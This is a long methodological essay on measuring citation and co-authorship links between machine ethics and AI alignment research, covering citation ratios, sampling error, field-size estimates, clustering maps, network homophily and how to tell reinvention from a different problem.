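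Authors mostly cite their own field, so a ratio below 1 is not by itself a sign of neglect. Suppose that 70% of the references in alignment papers go to other alignment work, which makes up 5% of the pool. The remaining 30% go to the other 95% of the pool, so the average ratio for outside work is 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32. A ratio of 0.4 would be slightly above that average.

The ratio also has a maximum that depends on size. Baccini and Petrovich point out that a country that publishes a third of the world's papers can never score above 3, while one that publishes 3.3% can reach 30. They describe an alternative that compares odds instead of shares. In the example it gives 0.40 and 0.59, so the choice of measure hardly matters when the shares are this small.

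### Dates, long lists and famous books

Authors can cite only work that already exists, which matters a great deal in a field growing as fast as alignment. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The model labeled nine papers from 2019 as AI safety and 999 from 2026, and the 2026 count doesn't include NeurIPS.

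A machine ethics paper from the end of 2022 might give 1% of its references to AI safety. By then, the three conferences had accepted 16,042 papers, of which 114, or 0.7%, were about safety. The paper's share of safety references is therefore 1.4 times the conferences' share of safety papers. Using the share for the whole period, 4.2%, would give a ratio of 0.24 and wrongly suggest that the paper neglected safety, because that share includes work written after the paper.

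Fields also differ in the age of the work they cite. *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (2013) notes that reference lists in some fields point mainly to older work. If philosophers cite older work than computer scientists do, they will cite less of a new literature even when they know it well. One remedy is to count only the citations a paper receives within a fixed period after publication. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (Gates, Mane and Gao, 2024) used a five-year period to measure citations between countries.

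Long reference lists produce more citations of every kind. *Source normalized indicators of citation impact* (2012) describes an approach that treats differences in reference list length as the main reason papers in some fields are cited so much more than papers in others. The difference in length between philosophy and AI may be smaller than expected. *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas. The Case of Analytic Philosophy* (2018) found that the average paper in its sample had 8.8 references in the 1950s and 44.1 in the 2000s. The 114,090 AI conference papers in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) average about 29 outgoing citations each.

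Using shares of references corrects for most of this, but a few very long lists can still dominate a combined total. *Normalization at the field level* (2010) favours fractional counting, in which each citation counts as one divided by the number of references in the citing paper. A citation from a list of 20 then counts ten times as much as one from a list of 200. For the five alignment documents in the hand count, this raises the machine ethics share from 13% to 16%, mainly because Muehlhauser and Helm's list of 186 references no longer counts for more than a shorter list.

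Famous works also make it harder to judge whether a citation count is low, because they receive a large share of citations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, publishes citation averages for AI safety articles. ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 imply that, among articles with an American author, the most-cited 14% received about two thirds of all citations.

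Suppose that 12 of the 20 machine ethics citations in the invented example are to *Moral machines*. Without that book, the ratio drops from 0.4 to 0.16. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first shows how often alignment authors acknowledge machine ethics at all and the second shows whether they have read beyond its best-known book. For the same reason, the ratio for machine ethics citations of alignment work is worth reporting with and without *Superintelligence*.

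### Sampling error

Even if alignment authors cited machine ethics exactly in proportion to its size, most of their papers would not cite it. With 29 references per paper and machine ethics at 0.5% of the papers available to cite, about 86% of alignment papers would contain no machine ethics reference by chance alone. A reader who finds none in a few alignment papers has therefore learned very little.

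A larger sample helps, but less than one might expect. Surgeons face a similar problem when judging the safety of an operation that has had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of the "rule of three": if something has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level.

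If a proportion *p* of all alignment papers cite machine ethics, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen papers does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n*. So if none of 30 papers cites machine ethics, the true proportion could still be close to 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 papers, none of them citing machine ethics.

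*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a small sample. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, the upper limit on the share of papers following one research practice was 27.8%, which is what a standard formula gives when none of the ten does. The paper concludes that the practice "cannot be common in alignment research", but that limit allows for a quarter of papers following it, which would be fairly common.

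Sampling error affects the ratios too. If each reference in the invented example were an independent choice, the 95% range would be roughly 0.24 to 0.62 for alignment and 0.50 to 0.72 for machine ethics. These ranges overlap, so the example does not establish that alignment authors are more neglectful.

The real uncertainty would be greater, because references are not independent. Eleven of Yampolskiy's 13 machine ethics citations come from one paragraph, so a sample with his paper would look very different from one without it. The sampling error should therefore be calculated from the variation between papers, treating each paper's reference list as a single unit. None of these formulas apply to the hand counts of eight documents, because those documents were not chosen at random.

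### How large are the two literatures?

The ratio needs each literature's share of the pool, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

The lowest estimate of the number of machine ethics papers comes from author keywords. In the KTH classification, 14 papers in one class have the keyword "machine ethics", and these account for 74% of its uses in the database. That implies a total of about 19 papers, which is too few, since the survey by Tolmeijer et al. alone covers 49. A second survey, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, kept 62 of 605 search results. The two surveys overlap very little, so together they cover roughly 100 papers, but they leave out most of the philosophical work.

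At the other extreme, PhilArchive's *Results for 'Machine ethics'*, a search of an open archive of philosophy papers, returns 979 items, including one on whether casinos should disclose the mathematics of slot machines. One coder applied the counting rule for machine ethics items to the titles and abstracts of the first 30 results. Sixteen clearly qualified (eight of the first ten, five of the next ten and three of the last ten), and three were doubtful. If the rate keeps falling, the archive holds fewer than 300 machine ethics works, but it lacks many computer science papers. A plausible range for the whole field is 100 to 1,000 works.

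Estimates for alignment vary even more, because most of them are estimates for AI safety. ETO found no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research, so it wrote its own definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls that definition "very broad" and counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. An earlier ETO release, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the main themes, and few alignment researchers would consider all of these part of their field.

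| Estimate | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Alignment training at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 457 |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Alignment in a language-processing archive, 2022–2025 | 497 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | All AI safety at the same three conferences | 2,328 |
| Roytburg and Miller | "Pure" safety at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 |
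| ETO | AI safety, very broadly defined, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

The last figure is calculated from ETO's statement that 11,829 articles with American authors make up 21% of the total. The first two cover different venues and add up to about 950, a reasonable minimum for alignment that leaves out forum posts and most preprints.

The size of the pool is also open to argument. One option is all research on AI. ETO counts 261,681 AI articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 14% of the world total, which puts that total at almost 1.9 million. Another option is a pool of related work, for which ETO's 56,000 safety articles can serve as a rough stand-in. The next table keeps the invented rate of 0.2% for alignment papers citing machine ethics and changes only the sizes:

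| Pool | Ratio if machine ethics has 100 works | Ratio if it has 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly defined AI safety | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| All AI research | 37 | 3.7 |

The same citation rate could therefore mean that alignment authors cite machine ethics at a ninth of the expected rate or at 37 times that rate. These figures are very rough because the size estimates cover different years, but using estimates from the same years would not close a gap that wide. For citations in the other direction, the invented rate of 3% is between 1 and about 59 times the expected rate if the pool is all AI research, depending on whether alignment has 56,000 papers or 950.

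The larger pool also makes the test easy to pass, because most AI research has nothing to do with moral decisions. Almost any field with an interest in human values would cite machine ethics more often than a random draw from all of AI. Using the smaller pool comes closer to testing what people mean when they say the two fields ignore each other.

### Comparison pairs

Comparing the count with that for another pair of fields can avoid the problem of size. Robot ethics, which studies moral questions about the design and use of robots, is a good candidate. Like machine ethics, it attracts both philosophers and engineers, and PhilArchive's category page for machine ethics lists robot ethics as a separate subject.

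The most useful comparison is between how often robot ethics papers cite machine ethics and how often alignment papers do. Suppose machine ethics receives a share *a* of the references in alignment papers and a share *b* of those in robot ethics papers, and makes up a share *s* of the pool. Dividing *a*/*s* by *b*/*s* gives *a*/*b*, so *s* cancels out. If robot ethics papers gave 2% of their references to machine ethics and alignment papers gave 0.2%, alignment papers would cite it a tenth as often, whether machine ethics had 100 works or 1,000.

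The comparison also controls for the age of machine ethics, its famous books and the gaps in its database records, provided that the citing papers come from the same years and are counted the same way. It doesn't control for differences between the citing authors. To control for those, one can compare how often machine ethics papers cite robot ethics with how often they cite alignment. The citing authors and their habits are then the same, but the two cited literatures differ in size, so one needs the size estimates again.

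Robot ethics may be too close to machine ethics to be a fair standard of comparison. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* used "robot ethics" as an alternative search term for machine ethics. Some people write in both fields and cite themselves, which would make almost any other pair of fields look distant. Gates and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by removing every citation between papers that shared an author or an institution. Papers that belong to both fields would need a separate line, just as the counting rule requires for items of both kinds.

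Using several comparison fields is safer than relying on one. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) studied which fields natural language processing researchers cite. It compared each field's share of those citations with the average share that field received across 23 fields, which avoided the need to estimate the field's size. Psychology was the third most cited field outside computer science, but its share was five percentage points below its average because other fields cite psychology a great deal.

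Some of the comparison fields should come from the rest of AI, because low citation of philosophy may not be peculiar to alignment. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that early AI researchers cited philosophy heavily, whereas modern ones cite mostly mathematics and computer science. They also found that other fields' citations of AI had not kept pace with its growing output, so it would not be unusual if machine ethicists' citations of alignment lagged behind that field's growth. Research on algorithmic fairness would be a good second comparison, since it also deals with moral questions but overlaps less with machine ethics than robot ethics does. If alignment papers cite machine ethics less than robot ethics papers do but more than fairness papers do, their count would be hard to call low.

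## What citation clusters and co-authorship networks show

The hand counts covered only eight documents. Maps of research can cover millions of papers because a program draws them from database records. On one map from 2017, machine ethics is in the same small group as early work on catastrophic AI risk. A large study of co-authorship found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write mostly with people from their own field, although some of its results are close to what chance would produce. Neither the map nor the study measures how often machine ethics and alignment papers cite each other.

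### How citation clustering works

A clustering program treats each paper as a point and each citation as a link between two points. It then searches for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. A common measure of success is modularity:

modularity = share of links that stay inside groups − share that would stay inside if papers were linked at random

Two fields can form separate clusters without ignoring each other. Suppose that machine ethics and alignment papers have eight links inside each field and four between the fields, so 16 of the 20 links (80%) stay inside a field. Random linking would keep 50% inside, because each field has half of the link ends. Modularity is the difference between these two shares, which here is 0.3. Putting all the papers in one group would make both shares 100% and the modularity zero. A program that maximizes modularity would therefore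 keep the fields separate, even though a fifth of the links cross between them.

A shared cluster can also mislead, because clustering software may merge two small literatures that cite each other only a handful of times. In a database of 30 million papers, chance would produce almost no citations between them, so even a few are far more than expected. The software usually has a setting for how fine the clusters should be, so whether two neighbouring literatures share one depends partly on the setting the mapmaker chose.

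Programs that cluster papers by citation usually ignore the direction of a citation. If alignment papers cited machine ethics papers but were never cited back, the two fields could still end up in one cluster.

### Machine ethics in the KTH classification

KTH's *Classification of Journal Articles 1980-2016 (update 2017Q1)* sorts 30.5 million articles from Web of Science by their direct citations. It has four levels, from 25 broad classes down to very small ones. One of the small classes has 283 papers and takes its label from three keywords: "machine ethics", "infosphere" and "machine morality". KTH lists ten core articles for this class, including these six:

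| Core article | Subject | References to papers in the class | Share of indexed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) | Catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 28 | 47% |
| Hew (2014) | Whether artificial moral agents are feasible | 13 | 76% |
| Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) | Safety engineering for AGI | 11 | 73% |
| Tonkens (2009) | A challenge for machine ethics | 9 | 90% |
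| Anderson and Anderson (2015) | Ethical behaviour in autonomous systems | 7 | 100% |
| Tonkens (2012) | Creating virtuous machines | 6 | 100% |

A program that uses only citations put journal articles on the dangers of AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, in the same class as papers by Tonkens and the Andersons. This suggests that the articles were not completely separate from machine ethics. The paper by Yampolskiy and Fox is the clearest case, since about 11 of its 15 indexed references are to papers in this class. That fits the paper's opening, which lists many works on machine ethics.

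But this is only weak evidence of contact. Yampolskiy co-wrote both articles on AGI, so their place in the class may reflect one person's reading. KTH also ranks core articles partly by how many papers in the class they cite. It records only four citations to the 2015 survey and two to his paper with Fox, so there is little sign that machine ethicists cited them back.

The class is small but broad, and includes papers on military robots, a core article called "What is data ethics?" and 14 papers from the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. KTH does not list which papers the 2015 survey cites, and some of its 28 references may be to other work on advanced AI.

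Missing references are probably the most serious problem. Papers in the class have 34.4 references on average, but the database covers only 20% of them, so the program grouped each paper using about seven references. Most of the books, chapters and symposium papers that machine ethicists cite would not have affected the result.

The groups change easily between versions of the classification, though machine ethics itself probably did not change its subject so quickly. In an earlier version, KTH placed machine ethics with the philosophy of information, in a class of 345 papers under business ethics. The 2017 version moved the class to information privacy. In a later version, based on the 31.5 million articles in KTH's *Classification of Journal Articles*, the class has 316 papers and belongs to engineering ethics.

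The keyword "AI safety" moved too. In the earlier version, one of the two papers that used it was in a separate class, which KTH placed under computer security. In the later version, both are in the machine ethics class. This could be the result of a single paper changing class, so it may not mean that the two fields are coming together. The whole database has only two papers with the keyword, so even the later version must predate most of the alignment literature.

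### The CSET and ETO maps

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre, made a larger map from several databases, including arXiv. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used it to look for research on robustness, which concerns systems that fail in unusual conditions; interpretability, which concerns how models work inside; and reward learning, in which a machine learns what its goal should be.

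They started with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used their keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and then samples of abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total. Three were on robustness, two on interpretability and three on reward learning.

Reward learning is the topic closest to machine ethics, because a machine that learns its goals from people might learn moral ones. But all three reward learning clusters belonged to research on human-robot interaction. Many of the papers described efforts to make robots more responsive to individual users, and Toner and Acharya found the topic an awkward fit for AI safety. Their estimates of relevance were also rough, with the inverse reinforcement learning cluster listed at 81% in one table and 56% in another.

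They also describe a ninth cluster, a "grab bag" of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the cluster's second most cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near* and just ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One of the best-known technical agendas in alignment was therefore in a different cluster from the research on learning rewards. Alignment had no single cluster of its own, so it is hard to say how far machine ethics was from alignment on this map.

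Toner and Acharya did not set out to test whether machine ethics and AI alignment were separate fields. They did not use "machine ethics" as a search term, and they required half of a cluster's papers to be about AI, which could have excluded a cluster made up mainly of philosophy papers. The absence of machine ethics from their results is therefore not evidence that the fields were separate.

The clusters in the brief no longer exist in their original form. An August 2021 update to the map replaced them with similar ones before the brief came out. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which now publishes the map, changed the clustering method in December 2025 and introduced nearly 92,000 new clusters. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that the old method sometimes grouped papers on very different subjects because one happened to cite another. The new method uses both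 citations and the similarity of titles and abstracts.

Clustering papers by shared vocabulary makes a map of the literature better for finding research on a topic but worse for testing whether two fields cite each other. For example, a machine ethicist and an alignment researcher might both write about learning moral judgements from examples, in similar words, without citing each other. The shared vocabulary could put their papers in one cluster and hide the missing citation.

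The new clusters also provide little information about recent work. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the clusters, papers less than 1,000 days old are not used to form them. The program adds each of these papers afterwards to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. For the December 2025 clusters, the cut-off was around March 2023, so most alignment research from after ChatGPT's release did not affect their boundaries.

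The map still has some pure citation data. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the map, each cluster has one list of the other clusters that cite it most often and another of those it cites most often. Someone who found a machine ethics cluster could check whether any alignment clusters were on its lists, and in which direction the citations ran.

### Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

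Roytburg and Miller's study provides the most detailed evidence on who works with whom. After filtering, their dataset contained 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper pure safety, pure ethics or mixed based on its keywords, and labelled each author the same way using the keywords from all of that author's papers.

They then removed everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors in the network. Of these, 1,233 are pure safety and 1,003 are pure ethics. The other 2,328, more than half, are mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields.

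The main result is about homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. It may seem impossible for the overall figure to be higher than both of the group figures, but they have different denominators:

- overall = (safety–safety + ethics–ethics) ÷ all links
- safety = safety–safety ÷ (safety–safety + safety–ethics)
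- ethics = ethics–ethics ÷ (ethics–ethics + safety–ethics)

Each safety–ethics link counts once in the overall figure but lowers both group figures. For example, 1,000 links made up of 469 between safety authors, 362 between ethics authors and 169 between the groups would give exactly the three percentages in the study. The same formulas fit Roytburg and Miller's other homophily results to within about 0.1 percentage points.

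These formulas do not account for mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated them. They cannot have left mixed authors out, because homophily would then be 100%. By their definitions, a pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has no paper with a safety keyword. Every paper in the study has at least one keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have written one together.

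Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned some mixed authors to a side in their calculation, perhaps by which kind of keyword each author used more, unless they used different labels from the ones in the paper. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right if many of those people were mixed.

The labels also create some homophily. Two people who write a paper together both get its keywords, which makes their labels more alike. A safety paper with ten authors produces 45 links and moves all ten people's labels towards safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with a null model that shuffled the labels, and found that chance would very rarely produce so much homophily. But shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using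 only the papers they had not written together.

If the two groups were about equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, around 50% of links would be within a group. The observed figure is well above that and probably reflects a real tendency to collaborate within one's own field, though the strength of that tendency is uncertain.

A second network, which links papers that share an author, looks less divided. Its homophily is 71.2% overall but 46.5% for safety papers. Excluding mixed papers, safety papers have more links to ethics papers than to other safety papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of people who write in both fields.

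#### Testing the bridges

Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors, about 46 people, were in 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were in 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite.

A simpler explanation is that people with a great many co-authors are on many of the shortest paths between any two groups. When people in the same network were randomly labeled as safety or ethics, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths. Only about five percentage points of their share under the real labels are related to the division between safety and ethics.

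| | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through the top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Paths through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Paths through the top 5% after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The rewired network, a different null model, keeps each author's number of links but assigns them to random people. The larger gap there shows that real collaboration is more concentrated than random, which would be true of most research fields.

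Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to see whether the bridges would collapse. They write that connectivity fell much faster than in the null models, but their figures give little support to this. The share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points after they removed 200 authors, compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. The share through the top 1% fell to zero after 100 removals in the real network and in both null models.

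#### How far apart the groups are

Roytburg and Miller's last test asks how many pairs of authors can reach each other through a short chain of co-authors. The preprint of their study has the full results, from which Roytburg and Miller conclude that the path between the fields is blocked more than chance would explain:

| Maximum steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
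|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

About 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected within five co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were shuffled. Pairs of ethics researchers are even less connected, at 15.0%. Much of the apparent distance between the fields may therefore exist because AI ethics researchers write in small, scattered groups.

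The 21.5% baseline is puzzlingly high. If the shuffling involved only the pure authors, safety–ethics pairs should connect about as often as the average pair, or about 18.6% of the time given the three observed rates and the group sizes. The higher baseline suggests that the shuffling also gave labels to mixed authors, who are probably better connected because someone with many papers has more chances to use both vocabularies. If so, more than half of the shortfall comes from comparing specialists with more prolific authors.

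Within three steps, safety–ethics pairs are the least connected of all. By seven steps, the difference between these pairs and the within-group average is no longer statistically significant.

### Why co-authorship cannot stand in for citation

Even a flawless version of this study would not settle how closely machine ethics and alignment are connected, because most of its ethics keywords concern subjects such as bias, privacy and labour. Alignment researchers could have close ties to people who build artificial moral agents and few ties to people who study biased hiring programs, or the reverse, and the results for AI ethics as a whole would hardly change.

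Co-authorship also measures something different from citation, because co-authors have to agree to work together, while anyone can cite a stranger. Shulman and colleagues, for example, took two of their four assumptions from Wallach, Allen and Smit without writing anything with them. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows active collaboration, whereas citations are noisy and run in one direction. They accept that they measured social and institutional separation, which does not necessarily mean that ideas fail to pass between the groups.

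Co-authorship networks work poorly for philosophers who write alone, because single-author articles add no links, however often people cite them. Four of the ten core articles in KTH's machine ethics class have a single author, including both papers by Tonkens. Alignment papers can have many authors. *What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post, describes a network of 200 AI safety papers with 1,815 different authors, or about nine for each paper. A network that combined the two literatures would have a dense centre of alignment researchers and some isolated philosophers, even if they all read one another's work.

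The post also includes a request for readers to name papers that are missing or do not belong. This is sensible for any hand-picked network, since adding one paper with 50 authors can create 1,225 links.

### Shared topics

Missing citations between two fields are more suspicious if the fields study the same topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared topics in 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. They listed 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks, first from its own field's list and then from both lists together. The second round shows where a paper from one field deals with a risk associated with the other.

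They highlight seven areas of overlap:

- AI decisions that people cannot interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements for a system
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about training data
- systems that meet different data from the data they learned on
- malicious use

The fields often approach these subjects differently. On explanations, for instance, ethics researchers ask whether a person affected by a decision can understand it and act on it, while safety researchers study a model's internal workings to monitor and control the model. An author could reasonably work on one question without citing research on the other.

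None of the seven areas is about machines that make moral decisions. The subject closest to machine ethics is the risk from failing to understand conflicts between different people's values, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found was almost exclusively a topic for ethics. Tampering with a machine's rewards and collusion between AI agents were among the topics that belonged almost entirely to safety. So the overlap between the wider fields gives little reason to expect alignment papers to cite machine ethics.

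Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two fields' language was in each year. They used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The similarity grew over time, mainly because safety papers came to resemble typical ethics papers. Safety researchers may have taken up subjects from ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the growing use of language models for writing may also explain the change, since these models tend to make everyone's prose alike. Both explanations are possible even if neither field cited the other.

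### Authors who publish in both literatures

Several people have written about both subjects:

| Author | Work on machine ethics | Work on alignment or AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Marija Slavkovik | Co-wrote the review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* | Co-wrote *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* |
| Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz | Compared ways of training machines ethically | Wrote "Value Alignment or Misalignment" |
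| Manel Rodriguez-Soto | Designed environments in which agents learn to act ethically | Put "moral value alignment" in the title of his next paper on the subject |
| Dan Hendrycks | Co-wrote the paper that introduced the ETHICS test | Co-wrote *Safetywashing* |
| Collin Burns | Co-wrote the same paper on ETHICS | Worked on aligning superhuman AI at OpenAI |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Wrote a critique of machine ethics | Wrote on AGI safety with Fox and on catastrophic risk with Sotala |

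The list is far from complete, and some of the entries are doubtful. Slavkovik's paper on alignment compares the two fields, so it does not contribute to alignment in the way that Burns's work does. Rodriguez-Soto may have continued the same research and given it a new name. A stricter test would require at least one paper clearly in machine ethics and another clearly in alignment, and Burns is one of the few people listed who would pass it easily.

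Citation clusters and co-authorship networks can place the same person in different groups, as they do with Yampolskiy. His two papers in KTH's class, written with Fox and Sotala, are about the dangers of AGI. A co-authorship network based on those papers would place him with safety researchers and show no link to machine ethicists. But the papers' citations were enough to put them in the same class as work by the Andersons and Tonkens.

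Burns's work is a useful test of the claim that alignment researchers do not know machine ethics exists. He helped write a paper presented as progress in machine ethics, and three years later he and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote that there was no need to solve human values. If one of his alignment papers cites no machine ethics, ignorance of the field is unlikely to be the reason.

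## Telling reinvention from a different problem

A missing citation is weak evidence of reinvention, even when the count is reliable. Authors who unknowingly repeat earlier work don't cite it, but most authors who are working on something else don't cite it either. In the example used to explain sampling error, 86% of alignment papers would contain no machine ethics reference by chance alone. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% probability that an alignment paper repeats earlier work in machine ethics, and then finds no machine ethics in its reference list. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

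0.20 × 1 ÷ (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.86) ≈ 0.23

A reinvention by definition doesn't credit the earlier work, so if the paper is a reinvention, the probability of finding no citation is 1. Finding no citation raises the reader's suspicion of reinvention by only three percentage points. To learn more, the reader has to compare the papers.

### What reinvention requires

A missing citation counts as reinvention only if five conditions hold:

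1. Both papers address the same problem. One check is whether each group of authors would accept the other's success as a solution to their own problem.
2. The answers are similar in some specific way. "Both learn from examples" is too general, because it describes most of machine learning.
3. The earlier work really was earlier.
4. The later authors could have found it, by searching for obvious terms or reading well-known books.
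5. No other explanation fits the evidence better.

The third condition matters because people misremember when an idea got its name. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Colin Allen recalled that he had begun by asking whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's ethical theories require. He said this later became the "top down" approach in his book with Wallach, which came out in 2009. But Allen, Smit and Wallach had already used the label in "Artificial Morality" in 2005, so anyone who relied on the interview would date the term four years too late.

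Failing to cite earlier work matters if reading it would have spared the later authors an experiment or a known mistake, but it is a lapse of courtesy if they would only have added a sentence to their introduction.

### Other reasons for a missing citation

Five other explanations can produce the same gap in a reference list:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The problems differ | The later authors could succeed without achieving what the earlier ones wanted |
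| Both groups drew on a shared ancestor | Both cite the same older work |
| The idea is too familiar to cite | People in unrelated fields use it without crediting anyone |
| The later authors knew the earlier work and rejected it | They dismiss it by name somewhere else |
| The later authors cite only recent machine learning | They also leave out older work from other fields that they clearly use |

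Norbert Wiener, whose warnings about learning machines predate both fields, is the obvious shared source, and Alan Turing is another. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* quotes a 1947 lecture in which Turing said that a machine must have contact with human beings so that "it may adapt itself to their standards". If two later authors, one in each field, both propose that machines learn values from people, neither may have taken the idea from the other's field.

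A third ancestor is Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on Asimov's rule against harming humans. Amodei and colleagues cite it in their alignment agenda, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) cite it in *Delphi* for the point that a general moral rule is easy to write in logic but hard to apply. Etzioni also helped build Delphi.

Knowing rejection is harder to detect, because people seldom write about work they have decided to ignore. Yampolskiy is unusual in having written a paper against machine ethics. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* contains a more casual example. Its author, who now works on moral reasoning in AI, had mostly thought that machine ethics as a technical field was "a waste of time". The proposals the author calls "obviously ludicrous" include translating Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language and using machine learning to imitate human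 behaviour, which the author refers to by the field's own term, "bottom-up".

Someone with that opinion might know the machine ethics literature and still not cite it. But having rejected a method is no longer a good reason to leave it uncited if the method later works. The author dates the change to around mid-2022 and says that before then, the idea that an AI system would show any moral competence seemed "fanciful". Researchers who dismissed learning from human verdicts when it looked hopeless, and then adopted something similar, have more reason than before to cite the early attempts.

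### Authors who knew both subjects

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz certainly knew of earlier work in machine ethics when they wrote about value alignment. In 2016 they criticised the moral Turing test, which Allen and two colleagues had proposed in 2000. A machine passes the test if its side of a conversation about morality is indistinguishable from a person's. Arnold and Scheutz argued that imitation leaves an "unbridgeable gulf" between the test's method and its goal. A year later they and Daniel Kasenberg published a paper on how machine learning could contribute to value alignment.

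Daniel Estrada, who wrote *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, noticed that the two papers drew "no strong connections between these discussions". He found this awkward because he regards the moral Turing test as a test of alignment. A machine whose moral behavior is indistinguishable from a person's conforms to human standards, whatever happens inside it. On his reading, the two papers were about the same subject but left readers to assume that the test had nothing to offer alignment.

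Estrada also gives the best defence of the omission. Alignment researchers, he writes, do not care whether a machine is a genuine moral agent. A mindless machine that turns everything into paperclips is dangerous, and a well-behaved one need not understand morality. Arnold and Scheutz had rejected imitation mainly as a route to moral agency, so they had no strong reason to return to it when they wrote about alignment. It would still have been useful for them to explain whether their objection applied there. Estrada's complaint is that this argument is missing, and citing their 2016 paper without discussing it would have raised a cross-citation count without addressing his complaint.

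### Written principles and learned behaviour

"Artificial Morality" covered top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs for moral machines. In a passage that Kim and colleagues quote, it said that a bottom-up designer might "provide environments in which appropriate behavior is selected or rewarded". This would also describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used on GPT-3.

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, is a possible successor to the top-down half. They wrote a list of principles in ordinary English, had a language model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to them, and trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted the principles better, and these choices helped determine the rewards for further training. People's comparisons still decided which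 answers were helpful. The finished system learned from feedback guided by written principles, so it is a hybrid in the 2005 sense. Bai and colleagues cited recent machine learning research but no machine ethics.

Two of the five conditions clearly hold. The 2005 paper came first, and *Moral machines*, the book that made the paper's categories well known, was easy to find.

The condition that both groups face the same problem is only partly met. Both wanted machines to behave acceptably in situations that nobody had planned for. But Bai and colleagues also wanted to stop an assistant from giving evasive answers and to make it harmless with fewer human labels. A machine ethicist could have solved the moral problem without helping with either goal.

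The similarity between the answers is also fairly general. Allen originally asked whether a machine could compute a moral theory, which would require someone to translate the theory into a program. Nobody had to translate Anthropic's principles, because the model had already learned from a large amount of text what people mean by words like "harmful" and interpreted the principles itself. This made the method practical, and the 2005 classification of designs did not include a way to do it. Combining rules with practice is also a familiar idea, since most parents do it.

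A closer predecessor is the 2017 paper by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz. According to Kim and colleagues, it proposes imposing ethical rules as constraints on what a machine learns from observation, so that the machine does not pick up bad behaviour. Arnold and his colleagues presented this as work on value alignment, so the hybrid design had reached the alignment literature five years before constitutional AI.

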